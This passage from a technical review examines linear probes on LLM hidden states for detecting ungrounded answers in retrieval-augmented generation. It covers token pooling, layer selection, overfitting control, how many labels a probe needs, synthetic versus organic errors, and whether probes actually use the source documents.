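| Hidden states used | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the answer, selected layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
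| Mean over the answer, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-to-last answer token | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Averaging hidden states across tokens beat using a single token in all 28 combinations of layer and observer, by at least 0.070. Even at the final layer, the average did better than the second-to-last token at its best layer. That token can in principle receive information from the whole answer through attention, but the model doesn't necessarily collect evidence of every error there.

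The last prompt token should score low, because its state can only reflect how error-prone the prompt is, but a score this close to chance is surprising. In RAGTruth, 69% of business overviews contain an error, compared with about 30% of answers in the other two tasks. If the tasks are equally common, a detector given only the task has an AUROC of about 0.68. The state at the end of the prompt should indicate whether the input was a restaurant record or a news article. Perhaps most of the 5,000 answers came from one task, or the probe overfitted.

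Length probably affects how much averaging helps. O'Neill and colleagues probed only the final full stop and scored up to 0.99 on news, but their hallucinated continuations are sentences of fewer than 40 words, each with a deliberately inserted error. RAGTruth answers are often much longer, and the error may be far from the end.

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives another reason to avoid the last token. Models sometimes drift off topic or repeat themselves at the end of an answer, which makes the final state noisy. The paper therefore uses the last token of the first sentence, where the answer often appears. This makes sense for short factual questions but not for summaries, because a causal model's state at the end of the first sentence contains no information about errors in later sentences.

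The best layer may also depend on which token is probed. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, Kossen and colleagues (2024) probed these same two positions and found that late layers worked best. But those probes were trained to predict a measure of the model's uncertainty, so the difference could just as well come from the choice of label.

### Picking layers without a full sweep

Some researchers rank layers by a simple statistic instead of training a probe on each one. Gupta and Buscaldi average the hidden states of grounded tokens and those of ungrounded tokens at each sublayer, then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages:

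$S_l = \dfrac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_1}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\rVert\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_1\rVert}$

They keep the five attention and five feed-forward sublayers with the lowest similarity, on the assumption that a larger angle means easier detection.

This assumption can fail because the cosine ignores how widely the states vary around each average. Suppose one layer has class averages of (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the second number varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cosine is 0.98, yet the averages are ten standard deviations apart, so a probe would separate the classes almost perfectly. Suppose another layer has averages of (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a standard deviation of 4. The cosine is 0, but the classes overlap so much that a probe would have an AUROC of only about 0.64. Gupta and Buscaldi's rule would lead to choosing this layer because its cosine is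 lower.

The table compares the paper's selected sublayers with one random set of five attention and five feed-forward sublayers, for onset tokens in SmolLM2's answers.

| Classifier | F1, selected sublayers | F1, random sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BiLSTM | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| BiLSTM and CRF | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| BiLSTM, attention and CRF | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Precision and recall were also higher with the random set for all four classifiers. The perceptron's PR-AUC rose from 0.330 to 0.380, though its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. These results remove the reason to believe that the selected sublayers are special, but one random draw and one training seed are too few to show that random sublayers are better. Ten sublayers scattered through a network will probably include several useful ones, so the comparison is also weak evidence about whether the choice of layer matters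 for a detector that uses only one.

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) searches for the best layer with Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new layer to try based on the scores of earlier ones. This could save time when each probe is slow to train. For a linear probe on a model with 28 layers, trying them all is simpler, since one pass through the model supplies all the hidden states.

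### What a layer curve can show

A probe that does well at layer 4 may be detecting the model's comparison of the answer with the documents, or it may be using the answer's words alone. The embedding layer provides a baseline because it comes before the first attention sublayer, where each token's vector depends only on which token it is. Averaging these vectors over the answer amounts to counting its words, so a mean-pooled probe's score there can come only from the answer's wording. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of answers that mix Hindi and English, collects hidden states at the embedding layer and every later layer.

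A probe on the final full stop starts at chance because every full stop has the same embedding. Its score can rise only after attention has brought in information from other tokens. O'Neill and colleagues' direction generally emerges by layers 8 to 12, while CH-Wang and colleagues' probes, which pool over the whole answer, did well by layer 4. Part of this gap could be the number of layers it takes for information about the answer's words to reach the full stop. The score would then rise across layers even if the probe never used the source.

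Pooling tasks can also make early layers look useful. For four of the five models in Singh and colleagues' breakdown, the best layer on RAGTruth as a whole is shallower than the best layer for each of its three task types. One possible reason is that early layers distinguish business overviews from summaries. Because overviews contain more errors, this would help when the tasks are scored together but not when each is scored separately.

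A plateau is equally ambiguous, because the residual stream copies information forward. If a probe has weights $\mathbf{w}$, its weighted sum at a later layer $m$ is related to the one at layer $l$ by

$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^m = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{m}\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{a}_i^k + \mathbf{f}_i^k)$

The probe still works at layer $m$ unless the later sublayers cancel the first term or obscure it with unrelated variation. We would therefore expect Gemma-2-9B's plateau from layer 17 to layer 37 even if no layer after 17 did anything relevant. The plateau would look much the same if each layer repeated or refined the comparison.

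If different layers detected different kinds of error, an ensemble across layers should clearly beat the best single layer. CH-Wang and colleagues' ensemble raised answer-level F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02, which was not statistically significant, and they conclude that they have no evidence that different layers detect different things. Salehmohamed and colleagues' probes did better when they mixed layers, but the probes compared also differed in size and in how they combined tokens, so mixing layers may not explain the gain.

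The late rise that CH-Wang and colleagues found on news summaries may have a separate cause, the model's uncertainty, which should be easy to read from the last layers because they prepare the next-token prediction. Flagging answers to which Llama gave a low average log-probability had an F1 of 0.64 on summaries, compared with 0.43 for a coin flip. On dialogue and restaurant descriptions, where the late rise is missing, the same method beat the coin flip by only 0.02 and 0.01. This pattern is consistent with a late signal of uncertainty, but three tasks are too few to confirm it.

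A more direct way to separate the effect of wording from a comparison with the source would be to run the sweep twice, with and without the documents in the prompt. If both curves rise together in the early layers and only the one with documents keeps rising, the early score comes from the answer and the comparison happens later. To test whether layer 30 holds a copy of the information at layer 17, a researcher could apply the probe weights trained at layer 17 unchanged at layer 30. A high score would favor copying. If the score is low but a new probe trained at layer 30 scores well, the layers in between have moved the information to a different direction or computed it again.

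## How much labeled data does a probe need?

Neighboring words in RAGTruth usually share a label, so its 2.3 million labeled words are worth far fewer independent examples. If each word's label depended only on the label before it, $n$ words would be worth about

$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\dfrac{1-r}{1+r}$

independent ones, where $r$ is the correlation between the labels of neighboring words. Itkin's two probabilities give $r = 0.902 - 0.006 = 0.896$, so 2.3 million words are worth about 126,000, or one in 18. The formula applies to estimating an average, such as the share of ungrounded words, so it is only a rough guide for training a probe.

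Whole answers overlap too. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers share only 2,514 contexts, because six models answered each prompt. With $m$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

$n_{\text{eff}} = \dfrac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$

The 15,090 answers would count as about 6,000 independent examples if $\rho$ were 0.3, and about 2,500, one per prompt, if it were 1. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) splits its training and validation data by reference text so that no text appears in both, and it makes sense to count examples by reference text too.

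HalluRAG shows that near-duplicate training data can add little to a probe's accuracy. Ridder and Schilling ran Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B at four levels of numerical precision each, giving every version 1,080 prompts, two for each of about 540 questions. They trained perceptrons on each version's answers separately and on the answers from all four versions of a model together. The pooled data had roughly four times as many sentences but probably covered about the same questions. For Llama, pooling changed accuracy by between −2.0 and +1.2 percentage points compared with the average of the four separate results, depending on which internal state they probed.

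Mistral's accuracy rose by 3.2 to 5.7 points. Only about 10% of its sentences were ungrounded, compared with 21% of Llama's, so each separate training set contained very few errors. Ridder and Schilling also duplicated examples to balance the classes. This stops a probe from ignoring the rarer class but adds no new errors to learn from. With one version of Mistral, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across ten training runs.

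### Overfitting and capacity control

A linear classifier in $d$ dimensions can generally fit any labeling of $d+1$ points, even a random one. Each hidden state in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 dimensions, so a probe trained on 250 answers can fit their labels perfectly without learning anything useful. With more answers than dimensions, a perfect fit is not guaranteed, but the probe can still fit the labels closely by combining a real signal with chance patterns.

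Rathmayr and colleagues' probe on the 14B observer, trained with all 5,120 dimensions and the default penalty on large weights, had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its 15,090 training answers but 0.801 on the test set. The table compares test AUROC with and without a projection onto the directions along which the training answers vary most.

| Dimensions kept | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
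|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (2,048 to 5,120) | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| 1,024 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.882 |
| 512 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |
| 256 | 0.877 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.881 |

Projecting the hidden states to 512 dimensions reduced the gap between training and test AUROC from 0.087–0.202 to 0.009–0.013. It also reversed the ranking of the Qwen observers. Without the projection, the smallest observer ranks first because its probe has the fewest weights to overfit. Someone who didn't control for probe capacity could easily mistake this for evidence that small models represent groundedness better.

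A stronger penalty can replace the projection. Rathmayr and colleagues kept every dimension, tried 11 penalty strengths, and chose one using only the training data. Test AUROC rose to between 0.886 and 0.900, 0.006 to 0.010 higher than with the projection. Changing the penalty after the projection made almost no difference.

The two methods are substitutes because both limit the weights on directions along which the hidden states vary little. These weights are the hardest to estimate. For a direction with variance $v_j$, the standard error of an unpenalized weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n v_j}$, so a direction with variance 0.02 has a standard error 50 times that of a direction with variance 50. In least-squares regression, which behaves much like logistic regression here, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks the unpenalized weight $w_j^*$ to

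$w_j = \dfrac{v_j}{v_j + \lambda}\,w_j^*$

With $\lambda = 1$, the probe keeps 98% of the weight on a direction with variance 50, half at variance 1, and 2% at variance 0.02. The projection keeps all of the weight on the first 512 directions and none on the rest. After the projection removes the low-variance directions, there is little left for the penalty to shrink. The penalty's gradual cutoff lets the probe use a strong signal outside the first 512 directions, which may explain the penalty's small lead over the projection.

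Rathmayr and colleagues kept the projection anyway. They had decided beforehand to switch only for a gain of more than 0.015, and the projection doesn't require tuning a penalty.

Xiong and colleagues limit capacity in a third way, by giving their classifier only the sparse autoencoder features that have the highest mutual information with the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is ungrounded. Selecting features this way can itself overfit because it uses the labels, unlike a principal component projection, which ignores them. Among 10,000 unrelated features, the strongest chance correlation with the label would be about 0.25 with 250 answers, but only 0.03 with 15,090.

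### Scores by number of labels

In *Data-efficient Meta-models for Evaluation of Context-based Questions and Answers in LLMs*, Belikova, Polev and colleagues (2025) measured how detection improves as the number of labeled answers grows. They used three observer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three question-answering datasets. People labeled the RAGTruth answers, and GPT-4 labeled those in ExpertQA and EManual. For most of their probes, they took a middle layer's hidden states, summarized them as an average, a maximum and the last token's state, and compressed each summary to 30 components.

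The first six rows give AUROC, averaged over three random seeds. In each case, a fifth of the labels went to validation, so 250 labels means 200 for training. The last two rows show detectors that need no labels: GPT-4o with a simple prompt, and RAGAS, an evaluation framework that uses GPT-4o with specialized prompts.

| Labeled answers | EManual | ExpertQA | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|---|
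| 50 | 0.525 | 0.694 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.557 | 0.729 | 0.657 |
| 250 | 0.590 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| 500 | 0.605 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| 750 | 0.606 | 0.796 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.799 | – |
| None, GPT-4o | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.700 |
| None, RAGAS | 0.821 | 0.816 | 0.839 |

The paper does not specify which methods these scores average over, and some of its methods use attention weights instead of hidden states. The table is therefore better evidence of how scores change with the amount of labeled data than of how well a good probe would perform.

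AUROC was still rising at 500 or 1,000 labels, although Belikova and colleagues describe a sharp rise up to 250 labels followed by a plateau. Each step in the table adds a different proportion of labels, so the gains are easier to compare per doubling. On EManual, AUROC rose by 0.028 per doubling up to 250 labels and by 0.026 afterwards. On RAGTruth, the figures are 0.033 and 0.029. Only ExpertQA slowed down much, from 0.031 to 0.017. The curves do flatten when plotted against the number of labels.

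They also claim that 250 labels are enough to match strong detectors built on commercial models. With 250 labels, the average scores beat the simple GPT-4o prompt on two datasets but are 0.05 to 0.23 below RAGAS. Some individual methods did considerably better than these averages.

CH-Wang and colleagues provide a second, cruder comparison. To test transfer between tasks, they trained every probe on the same number of answers, drawn at random from the full training sets. They don't report the number, but it can't be more than about 650, the number of replies in the dialogue training set. The table compares answer-level F1 on the task each probe was trained for.

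| | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | about 3,300 | about 650 | about 3,500 |
| F1, full set | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| F1, equal-sized subset | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| F1, tuned coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

On summaries and restaurant descriptions, the probes kept about 80% of their advantage over chance with at most a fifth of the labels. This fits Belikova and colleagues' curve, in which most of the improvement comes from the first labels and further gains are slow.

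Other claims about data efficiency have less evidence behind them. Rathmayr and colleagues say their method generalizes from little data, but they did not plot its score against the number of answers. The 14B observer scored 0.803 in their cross-validation on 5,000 answers, but comparing this with the 0.894 score does not show the effect of more data, because they warn that the cross-validation scores are comparable only with each other. Ridder and Schilling infer from their probes' poor generalization that 1,080 prompts per model version were too few.

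Parchiev and colleagues recommend probes when labels are scarce and fine-tuned judges when they are plentiful. Their results support using judges when labels are plentiful, since the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge beat every probe on RAGTruth. To support using probes when labels are scarce, they cite Belikova and colleagues, who did not fine-tune a judge. Testing the recommendation would require training both detectors on the same small samples and finding how many labels the judge needs to outperform the probe.

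### Training on synthetic errors

Synthetic errors seem easier to label because an annotator who edits a text to create an error already knows where it is. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on either organic or synthetic errors and tested each probe on both kinds. The table gives answer-level F1; they did not report span-level F1.

| Training errors | Test errors | News summaries | Dialogue replies | Restaurant descriptions |
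|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Organic | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Organic | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| None, tuned coin | Organic | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Organic | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| None, flag everything | Synthetic | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on synthetic data was nearly perfect on synthetic errors but no better than chance on Llama's own. The amount of data can't explain this, because the synthetic and organic training sets were the same size. On dialogue, the synthetic probe beat chance by only 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the organic probe.

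The size of the errors may be part of the reason. To make a restaurant description ungrounded, the researchers removed or replaced a random number of the restaurant's attributes, from one to all but one, with an average of half. Llama's own errors are much smaller, often a phrase such as "fine dining". A probe can learn to recognize a description that conflicts with half its source and still miss one with a single unsupported phrase. A probe trained on small errors should have less trouble detecting large ones, and the organic probes did score 0.94 on synthetic restaurant errors and 0.90 on synthetic dialogue errors.

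News summaries show the opposite pattern. The probe trained on synthetic errors kept 0.23 of the 0.32 advantage over the coin, even though the synthetic set was smaller. But the organic probe had an F1 of only 0.17 on synthetic errors, so either it flagged only about a tenth of them or most of its flags were false alarms. The synthetic summaries are edited versions of bullet points that journalists wrote, and the organic probe had seen only Llama's summaries, so the synthetic summaries' hidden states may all have fallen on the grounded side of its threshold. AUROC would show whether the probe still ranked the edited summaries above the originals, but CH-Wang and colleagues report only F1.

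Synthetic labels also took work to produce. For the dialogue task, the researchers asked ChatGPT to alter the source sentences, then checked every attempt and fixed those that had failed. They later called this workflow inefficient because it needed so much human editing. Existing detectors that needed no new labels did about as well on organic errors as the probes trained on synthetic labels. On news, SummaC, which tests whether a source entails a summary, scored 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the synthetic probe. On restaurant descriptions, ChatGPT scored 0.74, compared with 0.71 for the synthetic probe.

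### Labels for a different question

Question-answering datasets provide far more automatic labels. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on up to 428,619 answers, with no documents in the prompts. They labeled each answer based on how many words it shared with a reference answer. The table gives the AUROC of these probes on RAGTruth's test set.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
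|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering data, all dimensions | 0.642 | 0.723 | 0.662 | 0.706 |
| RAGTruth, all dimensions | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| RAGTruth, 512 dimensions | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.888 |

The Llama probe had 100,000 examples, about seven times as many as the RAGTruth probes, and the Qwen probes had 28 times as many as the RAGTruth probes. The Llama and Qwen probes still scored 0.162 to 0.236 lower than the best RAGTruth probes.

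Several differences besides the labels could contribute to this gap. The question-answering probes used all dimensions, a different layer, and observers with weights compressed to 4 bits. Comparing them with the RAGTruth probes that also used all dimensions narrows the gap to 0.080–0.208, but this comparison probably unfairly favors the question-answering data. With 428,619 answers, even the 14B probe has over 80 examples per weight, so it should overfit far less than the RAGTruth probe, which has about three.

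The main difference is what the labels mean. An answer can be correct without support in the documents, and the observer had no documents to compare it with. More examples only make the probe better at predicting the wrong label. The experiment doesn't show whether a large set of automatic labels for groundedness would help.

Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, measure how far the distribution of an answer's hidden states lies from that of its prompt. When labeled hallucinations are unavailable, they use labels for a more closely related question, taken from natural language inference data, which record whether one text entails another. They report competitive results despite the change of domain, but this doesn't guarantee that an ordinary linear probe, which doesn't use these distances, would transfer as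 well.

### Planning for an answer-level probe

The evidence supports starting with a few hundred labeled answers. On RAGTruth questions, Belikova and colleagues' attention-pooling probe had an AUROC of 0.800 with at most 500 labels. Rathmayr and colleagues reported 0.858 to 0.870 on the same task, using 15,090 labels from all three RAGTruth tasks. The probes and some of the observers also differ, so the gain of about 0.06 is only a rough indication of how much about thirty times as many labels would help.

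The number of ungrounded answers matters more than the total. If 30% of answers are ungrounded, 250 labels include about 75 errors. At GPT-4's rate of 9.3%, it would take about 800 labels to find as many. Changing the prompt can produce more errors. In Ridder and Schilling's data, between 32% and 40% of Llama-2-7B's sentences were ungrounded with one template, compared with about 16% with another. But errors from an unusual prompt may differ from those in ordinary use.

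Labeling one answer for each of 500 documents is also better than labeling six answers for each of 83. For a sample this small, 512 components are too many, and a projection fitted on 250 answers has at most 249 directions. Since the projection doesn't use labels, a company could fit it on thousands of unlabeled answers from its own system and use the labeled answers only to train the classifier.

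Whether to pay for several annotators per answer depends on how the labels will be used. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ again be the shares of random mistakes among the answers labeled ungrounded and grounded. The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha-\beta$, so each label is worth about

$(1-\alpha-\beta)^2$

of a clean one. If half the answers are ungrounded and each annotator mislabels 10% of them, a single label is worth 0.64. A majority vote of three reduces the error rate to 2.8%, which raises the value to 0.89 but costs three labels. For training, 3,000 answers labeled once would therefore be worth about 1,900 clean ones, while 1,000 answers labeled three times would be worth about 890. The same arithmetic favors cheap machine labels, but only if their errors are random.

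The extra annotators should label the test answers, since labeling errors there distort the reported score. Test answers also take up a large part of a small labeling budget. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a true AUROC of 0.85, assuming independent answers.

| Test answers | 30% ungrounded | 10% ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.09 | ±0.15 |
| 500 | ±0.04 | ±0.07 |
| 1,000 | ±0.03 | ±0.05 |

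With 100 test answers, nobody could tell whether doubling the training data had helped.

A probe trained on labeled data may be no more accurate than a good commercial judge. In Parchiev and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4-mini with a prompt and no training examples had an AUROC of 0.888 on RAGTruth questions, 0.820 on summaries and 0.868 on business overviews, each within 0.015 of the best probe. A company with similar results would be paying for labels mainly to avoid sending its documents to another company, or to make each check cheaper.

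### Planning for a span-level probe

There is no comparable curve for spans. Belikova et al. measured only whole answers, and CH-Wang et al. and Parchiev et al. report span results for only one training-set size per dataset.

CH-Wang and colleagues' probes did at least as well on spans as the outside expert after training on about 3,500 restaurant descriptions (roughly 1,900 with an error) or about 3,300 summaries (roughly 900 with an error). It is unclear how much worse the probes would have been with 500 answers.

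Collecting enough ungrounded spans can require annotating many answers. RAGTruth has about 0.75 ungrounded spans per answer, so finding 1,000 takes around 1,300 answers. If only 9.3% of answers contained an error, as with GPT-4, and each of those had as many spans as erroneous answers in the rest of RAGTruth, it would take about 6,200 answers. A probe that detects where spans begin has the fewest positive examples, one per span.

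Boundary errors further reduce the value of each label. If 20% of the words marked as ungrounded are actually grounded, and 1% of the unmarked words are actually ungrounded, a label is worth about 0.62 of a clean one by the formula above. The first weeks may therefore be better spent writing clear rules for where spans begin and end than labeling more answers.

A team can also measure its own learning curve with little extra computation, because it needs to compute the hidden states only once. It could train the probe on a quarter, half and all of the labeled documents, repeat this with several random subsets, and score each probe on the same test documents. If the test score still rises clearly between half and all, more labels will probably help. If it has stopped rising while the training score remains far higher, the team could first try a stronger regularization penalty, which takes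 less work than labeling more documents.

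## Does the probe use the documents, or the answer's wording, topic and length?

Suppose a company's price list gives a delivery fee of £20, and its assistant tells a customer that delivery costs £20. If the company then raises the listed fee to £25, the same answer becomes ungrounded. A detector of missing support must score the answer higher after the change, but a detector that uses only the answer will give it the same score both times.

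Most test sets can't show whether a detector uses the documents or only the answer, because each answer appears with only one set of documents. If a test set contained every answer twice, once with documents that support it and once with documents that don't, an answer-only detector would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it would give both copies of each answer the same score.

A probe must react to the documents, but that alone is not enough. A detector that counts shared words would also react to the new fee, but it would miss the error in "six to 11 hurricanes" because the article also contains the number 11, in a forecast that the weather service had already replaced. The longer quotation in CH-Wang and colleagues' annotation guidelines includes that forecast.

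### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe scores well because of what the hidden states represent or because the probe can memorize. In a control task, the experimenter gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The labels mean nothing, so a probe can do well only by learning them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

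$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$

An experimenter could label a random set of words "ungrounded" and train the same probe on those labels. A high score would mean the probe has enough capacity to memorize a list of words. Rathmayr and colleagues cite the same worry. Their probe is linear and heavily constrained, which limits memorization but doesn't show what it has learned.

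Label shuffling is a simpler control. The experimenter shuffles the real labels among the answers, retrains the probe, and scores it on held-out answers. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher score points to a fault in the pipeline, such as using the test labels to select features.

Neither control tests whether the probe uses the documents. Suppose the word "delivery" is usually an error in restaurant overviews. A probe that flags the word would score well with the real labels and at chance with shuffled ones. This looks like a good result, even though the probe never used a restaurant's record. Detecting the problem requires removing the documents.

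### An answer-only audit

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Magata and Shimomura used forced decoding to run each answer through a model in three conditions: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, documents and answer. Their detectors use changes in the hidden states, or the logit lens, which converts each layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last.

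The first dataset is a stress test. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash received each question with its documents and correct answer, and wrote wrong answers of specified types. Detection from the answer alone worked nearly as well as detection from the full input. Because Gemini wrote only the wrong answers, a detector could succeed by recognizing Gemini's writing style.

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, a hidden-state probe had a PR-AUC of 0.97 with the full input. The answer-only condition accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. With a base rate of $\pi$, this share is

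$\dfrac{A_{\text{answer}} - \pi}{A_{\text{full}} - \pi} = 0.806$

where $A$ is the PR-AUC in each condition. The table works out the answer-only score for three assumed base rates.

| Assumed base rate | Answer-only PR-AUC | Gain from question and documents | Gain as a share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.14 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 85% |

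The last column shows the same result more favorably. PR-AUC can't exceed 1, so at a base rate of 50% the rest of the input could add at most 0.12, and it added 0.09. Some of that gain may come from the question rather than the documents. Magata and Shimomura describe PHANTOM as a mixed case where the context contributes something, but much less than the full score suggests.

The 80.6% measures how well a probe can do without the documents. It doesn't measure how much of the full-input probe's performance depends on wording, because the information in the wording may overlap with the information from comparing the answer with the documents. If a probe that used only that comparison scored 0.95, it would account for 96% of the signal at a base rate of 50%, and the answer-only probe would still account for 81%. A researcher would have to change the documents in the full-input probe's input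 to find out which source it relies on.

TruthfulQA, the third dataset, has short answers written by people and no documents. The answer-only signal was much weaker there, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently. The weaker signal supports the suspicion that machine-written errors are easy to recognize. Magata and Shimomura also ran one control with shuffled labels and another that presumably replaces each answer with a meaningless code. They found that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from simple leakage.

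An answer-only probe could be using the model's knowledge of the world as well as the answer's wording. For example, a model that processes "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" without any documents may represent the sentence as false.

The Gemma-2 study by O'Neill and colleagues is open to the same objection. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the supported and the unsupported sentences for their news summaries, so authorship doesn't differ, but only the prompt for the unsupported sentences asked for a made-up detail. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may contain patterns an observer can recognize. They suggest that beating simpler detectors addresses the concern about superficial cues, but all four of those detectors compare the answer with its source in some way, so none of them measures how well a detector could do from the answer alone.

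The audit covers whole answers and uses wrong answers prepared for the purpose. It doesn't cover token probes trained on errors that models made naturally, such as CH-Wang and colleagues' span probes. When a token probe ranks the words within one answer, the generator, topic and answer length are the same for every word, so they can't help the probe rank one word above another. But the probe could still learn that numbers and names are often wrong.

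The audit also does not cover mean-pooled probes on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes per observer to process the training answers and fit a probe. Repeating this without the passages and the question would fill this gap by giving an answer-only score to compare with their 0.894, and it would be faster because the inputs would be shorter.

### Length, task and generator

Rathmayr and colleagues tested some of the cues that an answer-only probe could use. They divided the answers into ten groups by length, so that they compared answers of similar length, and scored each task and each generator separately. The table shows the results for their best probe, which uses Qwen2.5-14B as the observer. The figures for task and generator alone follow from the error rates in the test set.

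| Feature | AUROC of the feature alone | Probe's AUROC with the feature held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.894 |
| Answer length | 0.664 | 0.881 |
| Task | about 0.73 | 0.859 |
| Generator | about 0.72 | 0.857 |

The probe's score drops by only 0.037 when it ranks answers from the same model, so most of the score comes from something other than recognizing which of the six models wrote an answer. A detector that could only recognize the model would reach 0.72, because Mistral-7B's answers contain errors six times as often as GPT-4's. Task and length don't account for most of the probe's score either.

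Each average holds either the generator or the task fixed, so the other still varies. Holding both fixed would give 18 groups of 150 answers, one for each combination of the six generators and three tasks. The three GPT-4 groups would have too few ungrounded answers to score reliably (42 in total), but an average over all 18 groups would still be informative.

Length also matters more for some tasks than for others. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.515 on news summaries and 0.482 on business overviews, both close to chance, but 0.712 on answers to questions, where the probe's AUROC is 0.858. Rathmayr and colleagues compared answers of equal length only across all tasks together, so the drop on questions could be larger than the small overall drop to 0.881.

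Some of the length effect is expected, because longer answers have more room for errors. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 10% of one-sentence answers would be ungrounded, but 41% of five-sentence answers would be. A detector that checked each sentence against the documents would therefore also give longer answers higher scores on average. Length is a problem if the probe flags a long answer even when the documents support all of it.

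Researchers can hold topic fixed with RAGTruth because six models answered each prompt. They could compare grounded and ungrounded answers only within the same prompt, where the question and documents are identical. If the probe still ranked the ungrounded answers higher, topic could not be the reason. The answers would still differ in wording and in which model wrote them, so a test that changes the documents would also be needed.

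### Questions that the documents can't answer

HalluRAG comes closer to varying only the documents, because it pairs each question with both relevant and unrelated text. But a model wrote a new answer each time, so the answers differ too.

Ridder and Schilling trained perceptrons on the hidden states and other internal activations at the last token of each sentence. They balanced the data by answerability and by label, so chance is about 50%. The ranges cover two layers and two types of internal state.

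| Questions used for training and testing | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 60–66% | 67–75% |
| Answerable only | 75–78% | 69–71% |
| Unanswerable only | 82–87% | 99.6–100% |

The perfect scores on unanswerable questions are weak evidence that the probe detects grounding. Ridder and Schilling point out that the probe mainly has to recognize whether the model declined to answer, which it can do without the passage.

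For Llama, accuracy is lower when one probe covers both answerable and unanswerable questions. Ridder and Schilling infer that the model encodes the two kinds of hallucination differently. The labeling rule could also explain the lower accuracy, because it counts the same refusal as grounded if the question is unanswerable and as a hallucination if it is answerable.

One of their side experiments fits this explanation. They trained a probe on Llama's middle layer using only answerable questions, then tested it on both answerable and unanswerable ones. Its accuracy was 48.4%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. A similar probe scored 75.2% on answerable questions alone. If the first probe did as well on the answerable half of its test set, it must have scored only about 22% on the unanswerable half, far below chance. A probe that had learned to flag refusals would behave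 this way, because flagging refusals works for answerable questions but gives the wrong label for unanswerable ones.

The probe trained only on unanswerable questions scored 64.6% on answerable and unanswerable questions, almost the same as the 65.4% for a probe trained on both. To do better, the probe would have to combine whether the passage contains the answer with whether the model gave one. These perceptrons are nonlinear and could have learned the combination if both facts were easy to read from the hidden state. Their modest accuracy is some evidence that they made little use of the passage, although the small number of training questions may also have limited their accuracy.

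Some probes could also succeed by detecting difficult prompts. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model is more likely to invent one, and a probe could flag whatever follows. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe performed near chance on the last prompt token, which suggests that prompt difficulty explains little of probes' success on RAGTruth. This is weak evidence, though, because the probe apparently didn't use even the task.

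### When a probe fails on a new task

A probe that compares answers with documents should work on unfamiliar topics and tasks, while one that has learned which words suggest ungrounded spans in restaurant descriptions should not. CH-Wang and colleagues tested this by training a separate probe on each of their three tasks, with equal amounts of data, and scoring each probe on all three. The table gives answer-level F1.

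| Training task | Tested on news summaries | Tested on dialogue | Tested on restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Dialogue | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Restaurants | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
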